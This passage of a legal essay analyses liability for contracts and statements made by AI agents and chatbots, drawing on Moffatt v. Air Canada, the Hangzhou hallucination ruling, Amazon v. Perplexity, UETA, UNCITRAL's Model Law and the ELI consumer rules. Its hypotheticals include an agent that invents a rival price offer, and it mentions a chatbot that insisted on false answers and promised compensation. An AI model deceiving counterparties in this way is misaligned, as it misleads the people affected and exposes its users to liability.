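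Mance's test is easier to apply to language models because it does not depend on a programmer's knowledge. But it helps only when the error is obvious. A reasonable supplier who looked at the order for 200 chairs would see a normal price and perhaps a surprising quantity. The firm's instruction to buy 20 would make the error obvious, but Mance had in mind what traders could learn from the market, which suggests that a private instruction should not count.

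### The chatbot that offered a refund

Unlike *Quoine*, which was about a contract that one side wanted to undo, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was about a false statement. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided the case. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family.

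Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of his ticket's issue date. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt did not read that page and bought a ticket at the normal price. Airline staff later told him that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

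Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between what he paid and what he thought the reduced fare would have been. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* (2024) reports that the airline blamed him for not following the proper procedure. The airline also argued, as the tribunal understood it, that it did not have to answer for what the chatbot told customers, because the law should treat the chatbot as an entity of its own. This argument failed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

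It then applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the other side owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed this duty to a customer using its chatbot and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

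According to Business Law Today, the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and the tribunal's fees, even though the linked page, the airline's best evidence, would have given him the correct information with one click.

Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it, but it never produced them. The decision therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company put a well-drafted disclaimer in evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a lawyers' mailing list, Low (2024) wondered whether the airline had relied on a clause under which only the written contract counted, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. Steve Hedley, whose message Low was answering, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

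In *Moffatt*, the tribunal awarded Moffatt compensation because he had relied on careless information from a company's chatbot. He did not need to show that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare, so the tribunal did not decide that a company must honour whatever its chatbot says, although people often cite the case as proof of this. Jason Wagner's situation was very close to Moffatt's, since he booked his holiday after Expedia's chatbot told him he could cancel for a full refund. Zack Giacomelli had not sold his car or spent money when BMW Toronto withdrew its chatbot's offer, so he would have needed to prove a contract.

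The decision also offers limited help to the chair supplier in case 2. The buying firm's agent made a false statement, as Air Canada's chatbot did, and the firm would struggle to argue that the agent was a separate person. But Moffatt was a consumer asking an airline about its own rules, which the airline knew and he did not. A tribunal might be less willing to find that a buyer owes a professional seller a duty of care when telling it what rivals charge. It would also have to decide what reasonable care means for a small firm that rents its agent and cannot inspect or retrain the model.

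### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In China, a user named Liang tried to hold an AI company to a promise its chatbot had made. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that he had used the chatbot to look up a university for a sibling's application. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus and kept insisting that it was right. According to Sixth Tone, when Liang produced evidence, the chatbot replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

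Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised to pay. The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The chatbot's promise did not bind the provider. The court said that an AI system "does not possess civil subject status", meaning it is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration of its own. The provider could still have been bound if the promise had expressed the provider's own intention, but it had not authorised the chatbot to make binding promises, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

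The claim about false information failed for different reasons. The court treated the chatbot's answers as a service, not a product, so Chinese law required Liang to prove that the developer was at fault and that he had suffered actual harm, but he had not shown any harm. The judges also worried that liability without fault would hold back China's AI industry. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* describes how Liang tried to correct the chatbot during the conversation, which must have made it harder to argue that he had been misled for long.

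Different facts explain much of the apparent conflict between the Hangzhou ruling and *Moffatt*. Both tribunals found that a chatbot is not a legal person, but in Canada this made the company responsible for the chatbot's words, while in China it helped the company avoid responsibility for them. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own fares, so a customer had good reason to treat an answer about fares as the airline's. Liang was using a general chatbot to find out about a university, and nothing about that service suggested that the company was offering 100,000 yuan to anyone who found an error in the chatbot's answers.

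Despite their different results, both decisions also required carelessness and a loss for liability over false information. Moffatt had paid extra for his ticket, whereas Liang learned the truth and, as far as the court could tell, lost nothing. If Liang had paid for a train ticket to a campus that did not exist, he would have had a loss to claim, but he would still have had to prove fault.

The court's two reasons for rejecting the promise would affect AI agents differently. If software could never express anyone's intention because it is not a person, neither the mistaken order for 200 chairs nor a correct order for 20 would bind anyone. The lack of authorisation is a narrower reason, because a firm that connects an agent to its supplier account has authorised some purchases. A court following the Hangzhou ruling would still have to decide which ones.

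### Permission to enter a shop

A user may authorise an agent to shop at a site whose owner does not want it there. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and buy them. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and that Perplexity had declined to give the assistant's visits a label that would let Amazon identify and block them.

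Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids accessing computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 a district court in California granted Amazon an injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity, even if its customers had. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the injunction on hold about a week later.

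On 4 August the appeals court lifted the restrictions on Perplexity's AI assistant accessing Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion, which calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, the judges thought that users were accessing Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity itself had probably not accessed it. They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using an agent.

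Under this ruling, the user's permission protects the provider against one kind of claim but gives the user no right to use an agent on the shop's site. The judges said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service with customers. Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's post, asks where that leaves users, since a ruling that they are the ones accessing the site might expose them to claims from Amazon. The opinion does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, or discuss who has to pay when the assistant buys the wrong thing.

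On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September, Amazon had filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the evidence shows that Perplexity does more of the work on its own machines than the judges believed, it will be harder to argue that only the users were accessing Amazon.

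### Businesses' systems and consumers' agents

None of these decisions concerns a user who tried to disown an AI agent's purchase. In its August opinion, the Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for such agents. Most of the software belonged to businesses that used it to deal with others: an exchange, a trading firm, an airline and an AI company. Perplexity's assistant is the only one that acts for consumers, and that dispute is about access to a website.

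A business that runs its own system can usually test it, decide what it is allowed to say and write the terms that customers see, so it is reasonable to ask whether Air Canada took enough care with its chatbot or why Boonen chose a particular price. These questions are less useful for someone like Geoffrey Fowler, whose agent bought eggs he had only asked it to find, because a court judging the care he took would have only a few minutes of typing to examine.

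In some ways, Pulsar and Tomita are the people in these cases most like an agent's user. Software they had not written bought ether for them without asking, at a price they had not seen. The majority still treated the purchases as valid contracts. But Pulsar and Tomita were professional, or at least experienced enough to trade with borrowed money, they had accepted the exchange's rules, and neither was a party to the lawsuit.

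Most of the bitcoin that Quoine's software sold for Pulsar did not exist, and Mance questioned whether Quoine could have had even apparent authority to bind Pulsar to such a sale. A user whose agent spends far more than the user owns could similarly argue that the agent lacked authority. Nobody had raised Mance's point in *Quoine*, so the court did not decide it.

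## Statutes and model laws on automated contracts

In the 1990s, long before language models could place orders, lawmakers began writing rules for contracts made by software. Most of these rules confirm that such contracts can be valid, but few help a user whose agent bought something the user did not want.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for American states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

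Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters' comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The chair firm therefore could not avoid being bound by the order for 200 chairs just because nobody there had seen it.

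The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without an individual's review. In 1999 the drafters had in mind software that follows preset instructions. But they expected that machines might one day learn from experience and write new instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition to cover them. An agent that runs on a language model probably fits the definition.

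Under section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer programmed to order goods when stock information falls within particular parameters. An order for 200 chairs from an agent instructed to buy 20 fits this example less well. But section 9 leaves the existing law of attribution unchanged, and the legal effect of a record depends on the surrounding circumstances. The firm would argue that these include its €4,000 limit, and the supplier would reply that it could not see the limit.

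The drafters stressed that UETA is not a general statute on contracts. Section 14 provides that a contract "may be formed" and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. Connecticut has a more direct rule for leases. Under the text on FindLaw, anyone who uses an electronic agent "is bound by the operations of the electronic agent", even if nobody reviewed them. A Connecticut firm whose agent leased 200 chairs would have fewer grounds to dispute the deal than one whose agent bought them.

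### Whose errors section 10 covers

Section 10 of UETA lets people avoid the effects of some errors in electronic records. Its best-known rule, in paragraph 2, protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy anything received because of it, and not have benefited from what was received.

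Suppose the firm's office manager orders chairs on the supplier's website and types 200 instead of 20. Paragraph 2 allows the manager to undo the order if the site accepts it without a confirmation page, but does not apply if the site shows the quantity and asks the manager to confirm.

Paragraph 2 does not protect a user whose own agent made the error. In case 1 no individual typed 200, and the faulty software was the buyer's, not the supplier's. According to the drafters' comment, the paragraph applies "only to errors made by individuals", while an electronic agent's mistake is a "system error" covered by the other parts of section 10.

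Some writers read the paragraph more widely. Diana Stern and Dazza Greenwood, writing for Stanford Law School, imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They think customers can reverse a purchase if their own agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and they point out that contract terms cannot remove the rights in paragraph 2. The Future of Privacy Forum also writes that individuals may avoid their agents' transactions if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the rules are largely untested, and they ask whether, on their reading, any purchase by an agent would be final before the user had reviewed it.

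The wider reading conflicts with the paragraph's purpose as well as its wording. The drafters wanted to encourage businesses that use electronic agents to build in confirmation screens for the people who deal with those agents. On the wider reading, the chair supplier would lose its sale because the buyer's software lacked a screen that the supplier could neither see nor add.

The argument is stronger when a shop supplies the agent. A shopper who mistypes a quantity in a message to the shop's own assistant is dealing with another person's electronic agent. But if the shopper typed 20 and the assistant ordered 200, the error would again be the system's. Asking users to confirm purchases is good practice under either reading, because a customer who has checked and approved an order will find it hard to disown.

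Paragraph 1 could help the chair firm more, but only if the firm had prepared for such an error. If two parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The Act counts a callback as a security procedure, and according to the comments, the rule covers machine errors. The firm and the supplier could agree that the supplier will phone before it accepts any order for more than 50 chairs. If the supplier skipped the call, the firm could avoid the order for 200.

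Under paragraph 3, a firm without such an agreement must rely on its contract and the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood summarise the American restatement of contract law, under which the mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party. That party must not bear the risk of the mistake, and either the other side must have had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Their example is an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to know of the mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note about the conference in Texas.

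Stern and Greenwood leave open whether customers accept the risk of such mistakes simply by using an agent. If courts decide that customers do, the law of mistake will rarely help them, even against a hotel that read the note.

### Whose action it is

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide in 2025. A model law is a template that countries can enact, change or ignore. This one covers computer systems that can act without a person's review, including those that may produce different outputs from the same input. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that software has a will of its own.

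Differences between national laws create problems for international trade. According to Kern's *From Code to Consent*, most German lawyers treat AI as its user's tool, while the United Arab Emirates gives legal capacity to "modern technological means" but holds the business owner responsible for them. Kern writes that a party to an international contract can invoke its own country's law to deny that it made a binding agreement. An order that is valid under the law of the buyer's country may therefore fail under the law of the seller's.

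Article 5 of the Model Law, like section 14 of UETA, stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 then identifies the person behind an automated action. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, such as the rules of an online marketplace, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests several factors for identifying that person:

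- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who gained a benefit or value from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usages and the parties' established practices

The aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. In case 1 this is the chair firm, which deployed the agent, set the budget and would receive the chairs. The provider does not become the buyer by operating the system for a customer, even if the software runs on the provider's own servers. Article 7 also leaves agency law in place. If a consultant used an AI agent to buy chairs for the firm, the article might attribute the order to the consultant, while agency law made the firm a party to the contract.

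Under Article 7(3), nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. The order for 200 chairs is therefore the firm's action. The Model Law also covers negotiations, so the invented rival offer in case 2 would count as the firm's action too, even though nobody at the firm expected it. Whether this amounted to misrepresentation, and what the supplier could claim, would still depend on national law.

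Article 7 does not determine liability, and the Model Law does not affect any claim the user has against the provider. If the firm has to pay for 200 chairs, any right to recover the money must come from its contract with the provider or from other national law.

### Actions the user did not expect

Article 8 deals with what the Model Law calls "unexpected actions". It starts from the principle that businesses bear the risk of what their automated systems do, then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold:

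1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The first condition is objective. It depends on what a user in the firm's position could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, whatever the firm itself expected. A court can consider the type of transaction, the parties' past dealings and any information the user had about the system.

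Most people who use AI agents know that they sometimes make mistakes, so Article 8 would almost never apply if that knowledge were enough to make every mistake expected. The guide refers to the circumstances of the particular action, which suggests that a court should ask whether the firm could have expected an order for 200 chairs. A firm whose agent had added a zero to another order the previous month would struggle to argue that it could not have expected this one.

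The surprise must also be serious. The guide records a view from the drafting sessions that an action is unexpected if the user, knowing about it from the start, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. If the agent had bought 21 chairs for €3,990, the firm would probably not meet this standard.

The user can meet the second condition by showing either that the other party actually knew of the surprise or that a reasonable person in the same position would have known. This is easier to meet than the test in the English law of mistake, which probably requires actual knowledge. Singapore's rule for parties who should have known also requires unconscionable behaviour, which Article 8 does not.

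Article 8 covers programming faults, transmission errors and interference by outsiders, as well as agents that work as designed but produce a surprising result. It does not cover a person's typing errors, but a 2005 United Nations convention does, with a rule similar to paragraph 2 of section 10.

If both conditions hold, the other party loses the right to assert the legal consequences of the action. The user can then deny that a contract exists or that it contains a particular term. The parties can agree to exclude Article 8, so a seller could try to remove this protection in its standard terms.

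### The same order with two different sellers

Suppose first that the agent in case 1 sends its order to a wholesaler that regularly sells 200 chairs at a time. The firm has a good argument on the first condition, because it asked for 20 chairs and set a limit of €4,000. But it fails on the second, because the wholesaler sees an ordinary quantity at the going price and cannot see the firm's instructions. The wholesaler can hold the firm to the €38,000 contract unless another rule of national law frees the firm.

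Now suppose the agent first asks for 20 chairs through a seller's online chat. The seller quotes €190 each, and the agent then orders 200. If a salesperson read the conversation, the firm has a strong case that the seller knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong.

The seller may reply that its chatbot handled the conversation and no employee saw the request for 20. That would make actual knowledge harder to prove, but a court could still expect a reasonable seller to know what is in its sales records. Otherwise, a seller could improve its legal position by making sure nobody read them.

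The rest of the conversation matters too. If the agent had later asked about bulk discounts, the seller could take an increase from 20 to 200 chairs as a change of plan. The seller would have little reason to do so if the agent's last message before the order was "20 chairs, delivery on Friday".

Even if the firm wins, Article 8 does not turn the order into one for 20 chairs. A court might find a separate agreement for 20 in the chat, but only under ordinary contract law. The article also does not address who pays to collect the chairs if the seller has delivered all 200.

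### Knowledge and proof

The Model Law does not specify whose knowledge counts when software handles both sides of a deal. An earlier draft contained an article on the parties' intention, knowledge and awareness. During the drafting, some suggested that a person's state of mind could be inferred from how a system was designed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The Singapore judges took a similar approach in *Quoine* when they examined what B2C2's programmer knew.

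The official record of UNCITRAL's 2024 session shows why delegates dropped the draft article. Some objected that it offered guidance rather than a binding rule, and that parties would rarely have information about the design of a system someone else operated. Another view was that courts were better placed to identify the relevant factors in each case. Without the article, a court would have to decide how to treat a log in which the seller's agent had noted that 200 was probably an error. Even if the log did not prove that the seller knew, it would be useful evidence that a reasonable seller should have known.

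According to the same record, the dissent in *Quoine* inspired Article 8, but the two tests differ. Lord Mance asked what reasonable traders would have concluded once they knew what had happened, while the delegates discussed the parties' expectations at the time of the action. Nobody at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded, so Quoine would have had a better chance if a court asked what a reasonable trader watching the trades would have known than if it asked what B2C2's staff could have known.

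The guide states that Article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof or create presumptions. National rules of evidence therefore apply, and they may well require the firm to prove both conditions because it is trying to escape the deal. The firm's own instructions would help with the first. It might need the seller's chat records and logs for the second, and the seller has little reason to volunteer them. The drafters considered making parties disclose information about their automated systems, but Article 9 leaves this to other laws.

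### Why Article 8 is optional

Article 8 is in square brackets, which means that countries may leave it out when they enact the rest. Some delegates wanted to delete it because they thought it unworkable and a threat to basic principles of contract law. Others believed it would make the law more certain and build confidence in automated systems. The delegates compromised by making it optional, since several legal systems did not accept its principle. According to the guide, countries can often deal with unexpected actions through existing law, such as the rules on mistake.

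Companies that trade with each other every day often settle these matters in framework agreements, and one objection was that a new rule would therefore add little. But a small firm buying chairs from a new supplier probably has no such agreement. Article 8 applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so it matters most in these cases. The guide also predicts that automated contracting will spread to more deals of this kind.

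Another concern was the difficulty of working out what parties expect when machines deal with each other. In response, delegates broadly supported an objective test. The test works reasonably well for the first condition, because a court can compare the order with the user's instructions. The second condition remains difficult, because the court must decide what the seller should have known about someone else's expectations.

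Some delegates also questioned the word "expected", because people usually have expectations about the benefits of a contract rather than each action leading to it. The suggested alternatives were to ask what the parties could foresee, or to require a significant deviation from what they expected. Neither is in the article, and the passage about fundamentally different terms appears only in the guide. A country that wants to exclude small surprises, such as one extra chair, could set a threshold in its own statute.

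Article 8 also treats software differently from people. UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same contract law whatever technology the parties use, and the guide acknowledges that this article departs from that approach. If an employee emails an order for 200 chairs by mistake, the firm can rely only on the ordinary law of mistake, but if its AI agent makes the same error, the firm can also use Article 8. Where the ordinary law is stricter than Article 8, as it probably is in England, a firm could gain legal protection by replacing the employee with software.

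The guide justifies the article on the ground that automation exposes users to more technical problems outside their control. That explains why users might want help, but the firm chose to use the agent and the seller did not. A better defence is that a seller who should have noticed a serious error has a weak claim to profit from it. But that argument applies equally to the employee's email, so it supports a more general law of mistake rather than a special rule for software.

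### Enactments so far

Few countries seem to have acted on the Model Law yet. The Parliament of Mauritius passed a statute on the same subject, *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which received the president's assent in May 2026 and will take effect on dates the government has yet to set. It recognises contracts that automated systems make with people or with each other. It also lets people withdraw their own input errors if the other party's system gave no chance to correct them.

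The Mauritian act has no equivalent of Article 7 or Article 8. If a firm's agent there ordered 200 chairs, the lack of human review would not invalidate the contract, and the firm would have to look outside the act for grounds to escape it. A firm under UETA would be in much the same position.

Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that the Commonwealth adopted its own template in September 2025 to help members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting. It also notes that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, which dates from 1996. More than 90 countries had enacted that first law by 2024, but that took 28 years, and two years is too soon to judge the law on automated contracting. The European Law Institute has drafted consumer rules and model terms for businesses that use AI agents.

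### Rules against blaming the AI

Article 10 of the Model Law prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. The drafters first considered making operators responsible for ensuring that their systems complied with the law. They decided against this because the operator may be an outside company, and the Model Law covers the parties to the contract.

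The guide applies Article 10 to broken contracts as well. If the chair firm's agent orders 20 chairs as instructed and then fails to pay for them, the firm cannot use the agent's failure as an excuse. Article 10 does not conflict with Article 8, because showing that software placed the order is not enough for a firm to rely on Article 8. The firm also has to show that the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was a surprise.

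California has a similar rule in a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It applies when a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, cites Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot but gives no example of anyone winning with such a defence, so the law's ban on it was a precaution. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Legislators responded with amendments that preserve other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault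 of other people.

Those exceptions leave defendants plenty to argue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in an analysis that AI can behave in ways its developers and users cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. In case 2, a Californian firm could not use as a defence that its agent had invented the rival offer on its own. But if the supplier's claim depended on carelessness, the firm could still argue that it had no reason to foresee that the agent would invent an offer. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, and judges will have to separate them.

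AB 316 is also easier to apply to a claim for damages than to a claim for a price. A supplier that wants €38,000 for 200 chairs is asking the firm to pay a debt, and a court might not regard an unpaid bill as harm that the AI caused. Even if it did, the firm could plead mistake or lack of authority, because the statute bars only the argument that the AI acted autonomously.

The statute may help the firm more in a suit against the provider to recover its loss. Providers develop or modify AI, so they cannot use the autonomy defence either. But a provider can still rely on an otherwise enforceable contract term that disclaims responsibility for the agent's purchases.

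## Special rules for consumers

Most of the rules described so far treat a private shopper much like a company. But people who buy from businesses for their own use often have extra rights, on the assumption that they have less knowledge and bargaining power than the seller. An agent that compares hundreds of offers may weaken that assumption, but shoppers who use one would probably keep their rights. The European Law Institute's *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* notes that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, a person's actual knowledge does not affect whether they count as a consumer.

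The European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers, has also drafted rules specifically for consumers who use AI agents. Its members adopted the 25 articles on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The articles are a model for legislators and have no legal force of their own.

### Purchases the consumer could not expect

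The model rules call an agent a "digital assistant" and distinguish two contracts. In one, the provider supplies the agent to the consumer. In the other, the consumer buys something from a business with the agent's help.

Suppose a shopper asks her agent to buy four dining chairs for no more than €800. The chairs cost €190 each, so she should pay €760, but the agent orders eight for €1,520. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attribute an automated decision to the operator of the system. The institute's interim report of December 2023 kept that rule and left questions of liability to the contract between the consumer and the provider. Under this earlier approach, the shopper would owe the shop €1,520 and then try to recover her loss from the agent's provider.

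Article 22 of the model rules would give her a defence against the shop as well. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), it limits attribution of the agent's actions to the consumer when they "deviate from reasonable expectations", for example because the agent malfunctions or goes too far. An order for twice as many chairs at nearly twice the budget should count as such a deviation. The outcome would be less clear if the agent had bought a set of six on sale for €780. That is within the budget and a better price per chair, but she asked for four.

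Such disputes are less likely if the shopper sees the order in time. Article 6 requires providers to build in a way for consumers to confirm a deal, object to it, or opt out entirely. Confirmation is safer than a right to object, because an agent that waits for her approval cannot buy eight chairs while she is asleep. A right to object helps only if she reads the message before the deadline.

Many people will want an agent that doesn't ask about every purchase. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, suggests mandatory "circuit-breakers" for such agents, which would require a person to approve purchases above a certain value or of certain kinds of product. Busch was one of the four lawyers who led the drafting of the model rules.

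Article 12 also requires the provider to disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as a commission from a particular shop. Disclosure would warn a shopper that her agent might favour that shop, but it would not refund any extra she paid there. Under Article 15, a provider that becomes aware of a problematic trading partner must warn its users. This would cover a provider that had caught a shop planting hidden instructions for agents, but it would do less about one that never checked.

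### Fairness to the shop

Article 8 of the United Nations model law also protects users from surprising actions by their agents, but only if the other side knew or should have known that the action was surprising. The institute's summary of Article 22 mentions no such condition. The table compares the two approaches for three orders the shopper's agent might place.

| Order | Article 22 | A test that includes the shop's knowledge |
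|---|---|---|
| Four chairs at €199 each, although another shop charges €190 | She has to pay | She has to pay |
| Eight chairs | She probably does not have to pay | She has to pay, because many households buy eight |
| Eighty chairs for delivery to a flat | She does not have to pay | She does not have to pay, because the shop should have noticed |

The approaches differ only on the eight chairs, where neither the shopper nor the shop did anything wrong. Article 22 protects the shopper at the shop's expense.

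Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this problem at the institute's launch webinar in June 2025, citing concern about fairness to traders when agents behave unpredictably. She also asked whether the drafters, who describe agents as tools, had moved away from agency law. Article 22 resembles a limit on a human agent's authority. But agency law also protects outsiders through apparent authority, and Article 22 seems to protect the user without giving the shop that matching protection.

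The "no barrier" principle, another part of the model rules, strengthens her objection by limiting traders' ability to shut out consumers' agents. A shop that cannot see an agent's instructions might prefer to refuse its orders. If the law prevents that, the shop can only charge more or ask the shopper herself to confirm.

The shop might instead recover its loss from the provider. It has no contract with the provider, so it needs a separate legal basis, and the model rules include a chapter on providers' liability to third parties. Suppose the shop spent €60 delivering the eight chairs and €60 collecting them, and then had to resell them for €20 less each. Its loss would be €280, and it would be reasonable for the provider of a faulty agent to pay that. Compensation for the profit on all eight chairs is harder to justify, because the shop would have sold only four if the agent had worked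 properly.

Tang thought some of the liability rules might burden providers so much that they discouraged innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the institute's contribution to legal certainty but also cautioned that some provisions might impose overly rigid obligations. A duty to offer confirmation seems unlikely to drive providers away, as OpenAI already says ChatGPT asks before it buys. Liability to every shop that loses a sale would be a much larger commitment, especially for a small provider.

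In the discussion that followed, participants considered insurance and whether providers are best placed to avoid the risk. Marie Jull Sørensen, who also led the drafting, emphasised transparency, accountability and strong protection for consumers. Busch has since argued that legal uncertainty could deter providers from offering agents in the EU and make consumers reluctant to use them. This is a good reason to have clear rules, but not necessarily rules that protect consumers, since a rule that made consumers pay for everything their agents bought would also be clear. The argument also leaves Tang's point about the shop unanswered.

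The European Law Institute is now working with UNCITRAL on contract terms based on both sets of rules, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Tang sits on the project's advisory committee. The drafters want the terms to be compatible with the UN model law, so they have to decide whether it should matter that the shop is innocent in a case like the eight chairs.

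### Fourteen days to change one's mind

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a consumer who buys online from a business can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the date of the contract for services. A consumer who withdraws from a purchase made by an AI agent doesn't have to prove that the agent malfunctioned or that the shop should have noticed.

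The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the shopper normally pays to send the goods back. If returning the eight chairs costs €60, the agent's mistake costs her €60 and some trouble, whereas keeping four unwanted chairs would have cost €760. The right even lets her cancel because the price has fallen. Suppliers would fear the same thing if companies could disown their agents' orders, but online shops have faced that risk from consumers for years.

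Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their sites, usually a button. Busch points out that agents increasingly deal with shops through direct software connections, which have no buttons, and asks whether the law should require an equivalent for software. Such a function would let an agent cancel its own mistaken order within seconds, but a faulty agent could also use it to cancel an order its user wanted.

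The right has many exceptions, and several concern things that people commonly ask agents to buy:

- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- goods made to the buyer's specifications
- hotel rooms, hire cars, restaurant meals and leisure events booked for a particular date
- digital content, once the supply has begun with the consumer's express consent and acknowledgement that this ends the right

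The withdrawal right also excludes passenger transport. A European in Geoffrey Fowler's position could not have returned the eggs, and a traveller whose agent booked a hotel in the wrong Paris could not withdraw from the booking. These buyers would have to rely on a generous cancellation policy or a defence under national contract law.

The exception for custom goods does not depend on whether the seller has started making them. The Court of Justice held this in 2020, in the case of a woman who ordered a fitted kitchen at a trade fair and changed her mind before production began. If the agent had ordered eight chairs made to the shopper's measurements, she might have no right to withdraw even if she noticed a minute later.

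The right does not cover private sales either. The employee in Project Deal whose agent bought a second snowboard from a colleague would have had no right to return it. The right also does not help people who never discover their loss. Someone whose agent overpays by €9 a chair can send the chairs back, but only if she finds the cheaper offer within two weeks.

British consumers have a similar 14-day right under regulations from 2013. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK, has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. It can, for example, fine a shop whose chatbot misleads customers or a provider that misdescribes what its agent does. But it does not rule on disputes over individual contracts, so a shopper with eight chairs would still rely mainly on her right to cancel. Twigg-Flesner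 (2025), who helped to lead the drafting of the institute's rules, recommends them in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* as a template for new British legislation.

### The order button

Another part of the Consumer Rights Directive could free consumers from many more of their agents' purchases. The trader must make sure that a consumer who orders online explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay. If the site uses a button, its label must state this obligation in words such as "order with obligation to pay". A consumer is not bound by an order if the trader breaks this rule.

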